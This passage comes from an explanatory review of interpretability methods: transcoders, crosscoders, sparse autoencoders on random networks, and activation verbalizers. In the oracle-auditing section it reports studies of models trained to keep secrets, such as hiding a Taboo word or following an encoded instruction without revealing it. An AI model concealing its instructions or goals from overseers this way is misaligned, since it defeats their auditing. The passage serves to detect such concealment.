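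Olah doesn't want the transcoder's Jacobian to match the original layer's perfectly, because of superposition. Suppose the original model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things. Whenever the concept is active, all ten neurons switch on, and the layer becomes slightly sensitive to those other things as well. Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for the concept and nine small ones that are only side effects, which a perfectly matched transcoder would copy too.

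Nobody has established how close a match to expect, but the scores of existing transcoders are low. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the similarity on a scale from 0, where the two Jacobians are unrelated, to 1, where they have the same pattern. A transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from features whose weights closely resembled a single neuron in the original MLP. The remaining features together scored about 0.05.

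Superposition might justify some of the mismatch, but the remaining features were also less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared resembled neurons. They also built replacement models from the MLP's most active neurons, with a small learned correction. These predicted the subject model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, despite reconstructing the MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on the subject model's predictions. Still, it shows that improving reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve the replacement model.

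### Two steps collapsed into one

Olah's transcoder replaces a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because a feature that reads from the first layer can write to every later one. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small subject by hand to show what this makes possible. It takes in four values, each +1 or −1, and computes

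$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

XOR means that two values differ, as with the switches of the stairwell light. The subject's first layer compares each pair:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Its second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If $c$ is 1 and $d$ is −1 as well, then $g$ is 1, and $i$ is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If $a$ equals $b$ or $c$ equals $d$, at most one of the four intermediate values is 1, and $i$ is 0.

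Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, using eight features at the first layer and none at the second. The transcoder is a lookup table, since four of the eight features each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write out the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect a matching pair and cancel unwanted output. Ordinary transcoders trained separately on each layer also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but the second layer's features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the subject does.

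An intervention shows the difference. When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, setting $e$ to 0 between the layers changes the subject's answer from 1 to 0, because $g$ alone isn't enough to keep it at 1. The cross-layer transcoder doesn't use $e$, so it predicts that the answer will stay at 1. Swapping two items halfway through a sort distinguishes mergesort from quicksort in the same way.

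Letting features write to many layers is useful because several layers in a row often strengthen the same concept, which ordinary transcoders show again at every layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path with seven steps of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. In their graphs for one capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. But in the ordinary graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the model being explained, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful in this case.

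Lange and colleagues recommend breaking the connection between the two layers to tell repetition from a real intermediate step. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only strengthens a concept that is already there, but fail if that layer depends on a value the earlier one computed, as $i$ depends on $e$ and $g$.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

The shortcut is attractive because of how the sparsity penalty treats *decoders*, the output weights that a feature uses to write to each layer. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each active feature by

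$$\lambda\tanh\big(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's strength, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W_i$ is a single list containing all of the feature's decoders. The length of a combined list grows more slowly than the number of decoders in it. If a feature writes to four layers, with decoders of length 1, then $\|W_i\|$ is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ rather than 4. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so each further increase costs less.

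Suppose that $c\,a_i$ is 1, and leave out $\lambda$. The penalty for one feature writing to four layers is $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, while the total penalty for four features writing to one layer each is $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$. In transcoders that cap the number of active features instead, extra decoders don't count toward the cap. Some first-layer features have to be active anyway to reconstruct the first layer, so the training objective favors using them to do the later layers' work too. The transcoder then replaces a computation of several steps with a single step, which is called *depth collapse*.

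The shortcut scales badly because a lookup table grows quickly. With two pairs of values, the answer is true for four inputs. With 20 pairs, it is true for $2^{20}$, more than a million, while a subject built on the same plan would need only 41 neurons. A transcoder can't collapse all of a large language model's computation into tables like this, but it might still collapse the common cases, because doing so reduces error the most.

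### Signs of collapse in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the pattern in GPT-2 small by training a cross-layer transcoder and, under matching conditions, ordinary transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones. The ordinary transcoders had about the same number at every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from the activations.

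They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using transcoders that other researchers had released. With ordinary transcoders, contributions to the predicted word built up steadily through the layers. With cross-layer transcoders, nearly all of the contributions came from the first two layers. The two kinds of transcoder came from separate projects, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

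The pattern is weaker in a more recent tool. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B a budget of 360 active features per token, which it could divide freely among 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 on average, although the early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to the small penalty for extra decoders. However, most of the middle layers received 12 to 14, and from layer 5 to layer 27 the allocation largely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct, so any collapse of computation in this transcoder is only partial.

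Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary finding from two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. This is consistent with unfaithful shortcuts, but a feature that legitimately merges the work of several layers could produce the same pattern.

The MIT licence, a standard text that software developers attach to their code, shows how much the choice of tool can matter. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues used ordinary transcoders to trace this prediction to two groups of late features, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for present-tense verbs in lists. The verb features were also active outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs but on none of 20 controls.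 Reversing them at modest strength changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these verb features. Its graph connected features for individual tokens in the first two layers almost directly to the answer. A researcher would conclude from this graph that Gemma simply recites the licence, but from the graph with the verb features that it uses general grammar with a small memorised correction.

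Lange and colleagues accept that the second account could be right. Reversing the verb features shows that they can affect Gemma's output, but not that Gemma used them for the original prompt. As with Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways, an intervention may activate a route that the model wasn't using.

### Does the route matter?

One objection to this line of work is that unfaithfulness only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. The Boolean subject shows what is at stake. A hand-made version of the shortcut needs only four units and no intermediate step:

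$$\begin{aligned} i' ={}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

The shortcut agrees with the subject on all 16 inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and 1. Outside that range they can differ. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d$, the subject returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0. The correct answer is 0 because the second pair matches, so a researcher relying on the shortcut would miss the subject's mistake.

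If the inputs stay within the range, no test of outputs can tell the two apart, and the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs. Lange and colleagues hold that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, since two different methods can agree on every input. The difference matters to anyone who wants to check whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, or to change an intermediate step. For example, setting $e$ to 0 changes the subject's answer, but the shortcut has no $e$ to change.

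Taken alone, the licence case shows only that one transcoder missed one feature, and all dictionaries miss features. The argument for a general bias rests on the penalty, which favours skipping intermediate steps wherever a shortcut reconstructs the output equally well. How often that happens in a real language model is still unknown.

### How researchers check attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model being explained. They suppress or strengthen a feature's contribution over a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range at the resulting values, and run the rest of the model with its attention patterns frozen. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, which makes sense if the model was then adding two numbers ending in 9.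 By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

Over 20 prompts, they compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the subject model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. They also made matching changes to the subject model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer.

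Ordinary transcoders had directional scores broadly similar to those of cross-layer transcoders, and in the largest models their errors accumulated slightly faster. If depth collapse made cross-layer transcoders much less faithful overall, these tests should probably have shown a clearer gap.

Some confirmations are nearly automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C. With attention frozen, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the researchers calculated that link from the same weights that carry the intervention's effect. The informative result is whether C changes too.

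Such tests also have trouble finding steps a graph leaves out. In the Boolean example, the graph would show a lookup feature leading straight to the answer. Removing everything the feature writes would turn the answer off in the subject, as the graph predicts, even though the subject computes the answer through $e$ and $g$. To expose the missing step, a researcher has to intervene on something that isn't in the graph.

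The scores for error terms can't detect this problem. A transcoder that reconstructs every case perfectly has no error terms, so the Boolean lookup table would get full marks for both completeness and replacement. Zhuo and colleagues' method raised the average replacement score from 0.577, with a fixed number of features per layer, to 0.617. This lets a researcher read more of the graph, but it doesn't show that the graph follows the subject's own steps.

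### Attempts to build more faithful tools

Jacobian matching is still more a proposal than a standard practice. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists it as one possible solution to unfaithful transcoders.

A different approach is to change what the parts of the tool can do. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one simple term per active feature, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, out of thousands in a typical activation. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace features with units that each apply a whole table of weights to the input:

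$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

The function $\phi$ switches unit $t$ on for certain inputs, and the unit then applies the table $U_tV_t$. With the same number of active units, this tool matched the Jacobian of the 18-layer research model's MLP substantially better than transcoders did. Larger transcoders also seemed to match it less well than smaller ones. But the new units can be harder to interpret. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" unit, and it isn't obvious what the unit contributed.

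To address depth collapse, Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is about four times that for writing to one. They hadn't tested this when they proposed it. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, another researcher found that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, which would make the tool smaller and rule out the longest shortcuts, though features could still skip steps within those layers.

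Shabalin and Piotrowski initialize a transcoder's features at the directions that the subject's neurons respond to, instead of at random. In a transcoder with about 260,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose input weights were at least moderately similar to a neuron's from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same reconstruction loss faster. Since the features began close to neurons, their similarity after training shows that training preserved the alignment. It remains to be seen whether the resulting transcoders respond to interventions as the subject does.

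## Crosscoders, sparse dictionaries and their machine-written labels

Researchers using sparse autoencoders and crosscoders can attribute a feature to the wrong model, or mistake a pattern in the text for something the network learned, even though these tools don't describe a network's steps.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A *base* model has only learned to continue text. Developers fine-tune it on conversations to get a *chat* model, which answers questions and refuses some requests. To find out what fine-tuning added, researchers can train a crosscoder on both models' activations for the same text. The models share one list of feature strengths $f_j$, but each has its own decoders:

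$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If only the chat model represents a concept, the base decoder for that feature has nothing to add, and its length should fall to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two decoders:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

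A score of 0.5 means that a feature's base and chat decoder vectors have equal lengths, and 1 means that the base vector is zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count a feature as *chat-only* if it scores at least 0.9. They trained a crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 of its 73,728 features met that threshold. Most of these features were also in the base model.

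### How a shared concept comes to look new

The cause is the sparsity penalty. In the original crosscoder, known as the L1 version, each feature adds

$$f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

to the training loss, multiplied by a constant. Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which this can make a shared concept look chat-only.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has a strength of 10 in the chat model and 4 in the base model, along the same direction. Let the feature's own strength be 1 and the penalty constant be 10. For each model, training then looks for the decoder length $w$ that minimises

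$$(s - w)^2 + 10w$$

where $s$ is the concept's strength in that model. The best length is $s - 5$, or zero if that is negative. The chat decoder gets a length of 5 and the base decoder gets 0, so the feature scores 1. It counts as chat-only even though the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength.

The second, *latent decoupling* ("latent" is another word for a feature), can happen when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept needs a decoder of length 3 in each model, and the feature's strength is 2. The crosscoder can represent it in two ways.

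| | One shared feature | A base-only and a chat-only feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt activations | correct | correct |
| L1 penalty | 2 × (3 + 3) = 12 | 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Active features | 1 | 2 |
| Score $\Delta$ | 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

The penalty is the same either way, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. It may even favor the pair if the two models use the concept in slightly different texts. A full description would then need three features, one for the texts in common and one for the texts specific to each model. The pair gives the same result with two, which leaves room in the dictionary for another feature.

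### Finding the false ones

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculate what multiple of a feature's chat decoder best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder has a length of 5, so the multiples are 0.8 and 2 and the ratio is 0.4.

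They then repeat the calculation separately on the part of the base activation that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it failed to rebuild. In cases of complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the part it failed to rebuild, while in cases of latent decoupling, it appears in the part it rebuilt using other features.

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with *BatchTopK*, which has no penalty on decoder length. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the others to zero, so splitting a concept into a pair of features uses two places instead of one. The table gives the number of features that seemed unique to the fine-tuned model, and the share that the researchers judged false because the ratio was above 0.6.

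| Models compared | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1% false) | 134 (0.7% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5%) | 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1%) | 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 (95.5%) | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 (98.3%) | 0 |

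The zeros in the last two rows mean little, because a method that finds nothing has no false findings. BatchTopK favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. A crosscoder may therefore leave out concepts that really are new. In the medical comparison, 55 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios below 0.4, and the decoder lengths alone would not have revealed any of them.

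Some of the split pairs also reflect a real difference between the models. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly identical directions. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. The two models seem to store these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

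### Labels from a language model

The standard method for having language models label features goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills and colleagues (2023). One model reads passages on which a neuron is active and writes a short explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

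Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that need less compute and have largely replaced it. In *detection*, the model gets the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it gets passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

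*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of detection. GPT-4o-mini writes a label for a feature from up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. A second copy then uses the label to sort 100 new passages, half that activate the feature and half chosen at random. The score is the share it sorts correctly.

This test is easy when the inactive passages are chosen at random. Suppose a feature is active only on passages about baking, but its label is "food". If 2% of random passages are about food, the second copy will wrongly accept about one of the 50 inactive passages and score 99%. If all 50 were about other kinds of food, it would accept every one and score 50%. Minder and colleagues therefore chose inactive passages that were similar in meaning to the active ones.

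The labelling model is itself opaque, so using it seems to add another step to the regress. Its output is easy to check, though, because anyone can compare its predictions with the recorded activations. This comparison only tests whether the label fits the feature, and a label can fit perfectly even when the feature reflects nothing that the subject model learned.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

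Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the larger models, labels from the random copies scored close to those from the trained models. Standard measures of reconstruction were often similar too.

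As a control, they kept a trained model's weights but replaced the numbers that represent each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The label scores fell almost to chance, whereas a random network given ordinary text had scored about as well as a trained one. In this experiment, the scores depended far more on the text than on whether the network had learned anything.

A random network still represents the token "Tuesday" by the same numbers each time, and enough of that pattern survives in later layers for a sparse autoencoder to find it. If one feature is active only on that token, a labelling model can write "the word Tuesday", and predictions from that label will almost always be right. A trained network's feature for sarcasm would be much more interesting but harder to label, and would probably score lower than the "Tuesday" feature.

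There is also a more general reason. If an input $x$ is a sum of a few concepts, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying it by any table of weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks might preserve sparse structure by turning a sum of a few concepts into a sum of the same concepts along new directions. The networks might even add to that structure. When Heap and colleagues passed a standard set of word vectors through a small random network, the outputs were easier to describe with a few features than the original vectors were. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

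One measure that did separate the trained networks from the random ones was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, calculated as an entropy in bits. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. Entropy is a crude measure of abstractness, since a feature that responds to unrelated words also has high entropy, as did the noise control.

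In some cases, the label scores did distinguish trained models from random ones. Random copies of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower than the trained versions, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between trained and random models. In models trained on chess games, sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure than in random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores can't show that a dictionary has found learned computation, but they explicitly don't claim that dictionaries fail to find it.

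### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. In a standard analysis, 16 of the 8,064 small volumes in the scan were significantly more active during the photographs, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

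The threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 tests, so about eight of the 8,064 tests should have passed by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, none passed. All the major software already offered the correction, but 67 of 260 relevant articles in one leading journal in 2008 had not used it, the psychologists report in the journal version of the study.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Its examples include sparse autoencoders applied to random networks and untrained networks matched to algorithms.

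They propose running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}$$

If 7 of 100 random copies do at least as well, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none of them does as well as the real network.

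Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes rather than dictionaries. Their probes predicted whether film reviews were favourable much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

The comparison with the salmon is slightly unfair to these tools, because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas even a random transformer's activations preserve the text. A dictionary that finds "Tuesday" in a random network has found something real, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to training. Méloux and colleagues accept this point for parts of speech, noting that the individual tokens already provide much of the information.

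They regard random baselines as a low bar anyway. They think the more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't help with that.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues demonstrate this difficulty with synthetic data, where the true features are known. They generated 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Then they trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on this data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

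BatchTopK was one of the three. In an easier version of the test, where every feature was equally common, it closely matched 3 of the 3,200 features, while a stricter variant called TopK recovered 99.9%. So although BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-only features from a crosscoder, the remaining features may not be the ones the models use. The result may not carry over exactly, because the invented features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts.

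Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's features against. Korznikov and colleagues instead left Gemma-2-2B unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they froze the encoder, which picks the features, at its random starting values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the decoder, which adds the features up. In a third, *soft-frozen* version, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or higher.

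They scored each version on reconstruction and on editing. In the editing test, they tried to make Gemma place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as the language people speak there. The reconstruction figures below are for JumpReLU autoencoders, and the editing figures are for BatchTopK autoencoders.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
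| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as well on labels, at 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual tests can't establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

The near ties are less damaging than they look, because a soft-frozen direction can still learn a lot and end up far from random. A direction that starts at a right angle to some concept can turn until its similarity to the concept is 0.6 and still have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. The fully random versions are a stricter test, and full training clearly beats them on reconstruction and editing.

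Even so, their scores are uncomfortably high. On a test of how well a single feature identifies a topic or sentiment, a BatchTopK autoencoder with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Guessing scores 0.50. There are 73,728 features to choose from, so some are likely to track the topic whatever their directions. The editing test also trains a mask to select which features to change so, as with a trained alignment map, some of the success may come from the selection.

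### Uses that survive the controls

The critics don't recommend giving up on dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements. When a feature suggests that a model has a hidden habit, the source of the idea matters little as long as researchers then test it on the model. Auditing exercises use dictionaries this way.

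A feature that reliably separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones works as a classifier, even if its direction started out random. People can use it as a filter whether or not it is one of the network's own concepts.

Claims about what the network itself does need an intervention and a fair comparison. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features from the chat decoders, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to those of the chat model. They took the 3,176 features with the highest decoder-length scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by rank. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

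Both halves came from the same dictionary and contained the same number of features, so the size of the dictionary can't explain the difference. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by the ratios picked out the ones that mattered, which ranking by decoder length had failed to do, and the results were almost as good as BatchTopK's. This is good evidence that the ratios separate real differences between the models from artefacts of training.

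Some of the features are also quite specific. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about Gemma's own experiences. Another responded to requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues added it to the question "How do I make cheese?", Gemma first said that it couldn't provide instructions, then gave some general information anyway. This shows that the feature can influence refusals, but since partly random dictionaries also do fairly well at editing, it doesn't show that Gemma uses exactly that direction when it refuses by itself.

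The crosscoder also misses a lot. Over whole answers, adding all of its features closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the activation it failed to rebuild carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour. It also cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one the model now uses in new situations.

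## Language models that answer questions about activations

The features of a sparse dictionary have to be labeled in a separate step. A verbalizer avoids this step by answering in words. But its answer could come from the activation, from the text that the subject model was processing, or from what the verbalizer learned in training.

### Inserting an activation into another prompt

The simplest verbalizers need no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, decode an activation in four steps:

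1. Run the subject on a source prompt and record the activation $h$ at one layer and position, such as the last word of "Alexander the Great".
2. If the second model needs it in a different form, convert $h$ with a function $f$.
3. Run the second model, often a copy of the subject, on a target prompt that contains a placeholder, and pause at a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's activation with $f(h)$ and let the model continue.

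The target prompt determines what the second model does with the activation. A prompt such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?" tends to make it name the word, while "Tell me facts about X" tends to produce a description. For "Alexander the Great", activations from successive layers produced answers about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander, so the first model seems to take several layers to identify the name.

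Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the activation in place of the X in prompts like "[X] Please repeat the previous message". Since language models tend to keep writing, they score how much each word $t_i$ of the description depends on the activation:

$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". After "Mount", the probability of "Everest" might be 90% with the activation and 10% without it, so its score is the difference, 0.8. After "popular tourist", "attraction" is likely with or without the activation, so it scores about 0. The verbalizer would probably have written low-scoring words anyway. A high score shows that the activation affected the word, but the word can still be wrong.

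Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. A correct answer therefore shows that the second model can get the information from the activation, but the model may have computed it in those layers. Multi-layer probes have the same ambiguity.

### Training a verbalizer

An ordinary language model is not trained on inserted activations, so it may handle them badly. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the remedy. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) add an instruction to a prompt, for example to talk like a pirate, and have a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then insert the subject's activations into a copy of the subject and train the copy to give those answers. In the 2026 version, Pan and colleagues call this verbalizer a "more expressive probe".

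Activation oracles use the same idea with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, of which 64,000 came from the LatentQA data and 600,000 trained the oracle to predict nearby words. They trained oracles for four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, training took about 10 hours on one processor.

### Oracles as auditors

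Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, they used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. They told each copy to reveal the word, inserted its activations into the oracle, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

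Another test used a version of Llama that follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. The oracle also beat the earlier tools at recovering what a model had learned about the user's gender. But on one of the three tests, researchers did better by having the model continue a prompt such as "The secret is", without looking inside it.

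For a fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, mixed with ordinary conversations. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on a harmless request for a joke, then gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, enough to identify the topic of the training. An existing method scored the same but needed tuning for each model.

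These results are impressive because Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracles only on the original models' activations. They also report that the oracles often guess. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* that the oracles' answers come without any measure of confidence.

### Answering from the input text alone

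In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether verbalizers provide *privileged information*, which researchers can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it. They started with a test from earlier work in which the subject reads a text about, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question, with no activations.

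| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. Patchscopes scored lowest, even though Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the second model in turn and counted the result as correct if any of the answers was right.

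The subject model and the trained verbalizer both store the fact that Americans use dollars, so the test can't show which model that information came from. A tie therefore doesn't prove that the verbalizer ignored the activations.

The verbalizer might also recover the input text from the activations and answer from that text. To test how well this would work, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations (*activation inversion*). They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.

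| Question | Trained verbalizer | Answer from rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Both columns average 0.64. Text rebuilt from only one activation was less accurate, and the best version averaged about 0.31. That is below Patchscopes' 0.38 but well above the 0.10 that Patchscopes got with only one attempt.

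These results fit the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that a transformer's activations preserve its input. The results show that a verbalizer could pass this test by recovering the input text, but not that it does.

### When the verbalizer and the subject know different things

Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies to separate its knowledge from the verbalizer's. Each person had six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. The verbalizer never saw the biographies, so it should be able to learn these facts only from the subject's activations.

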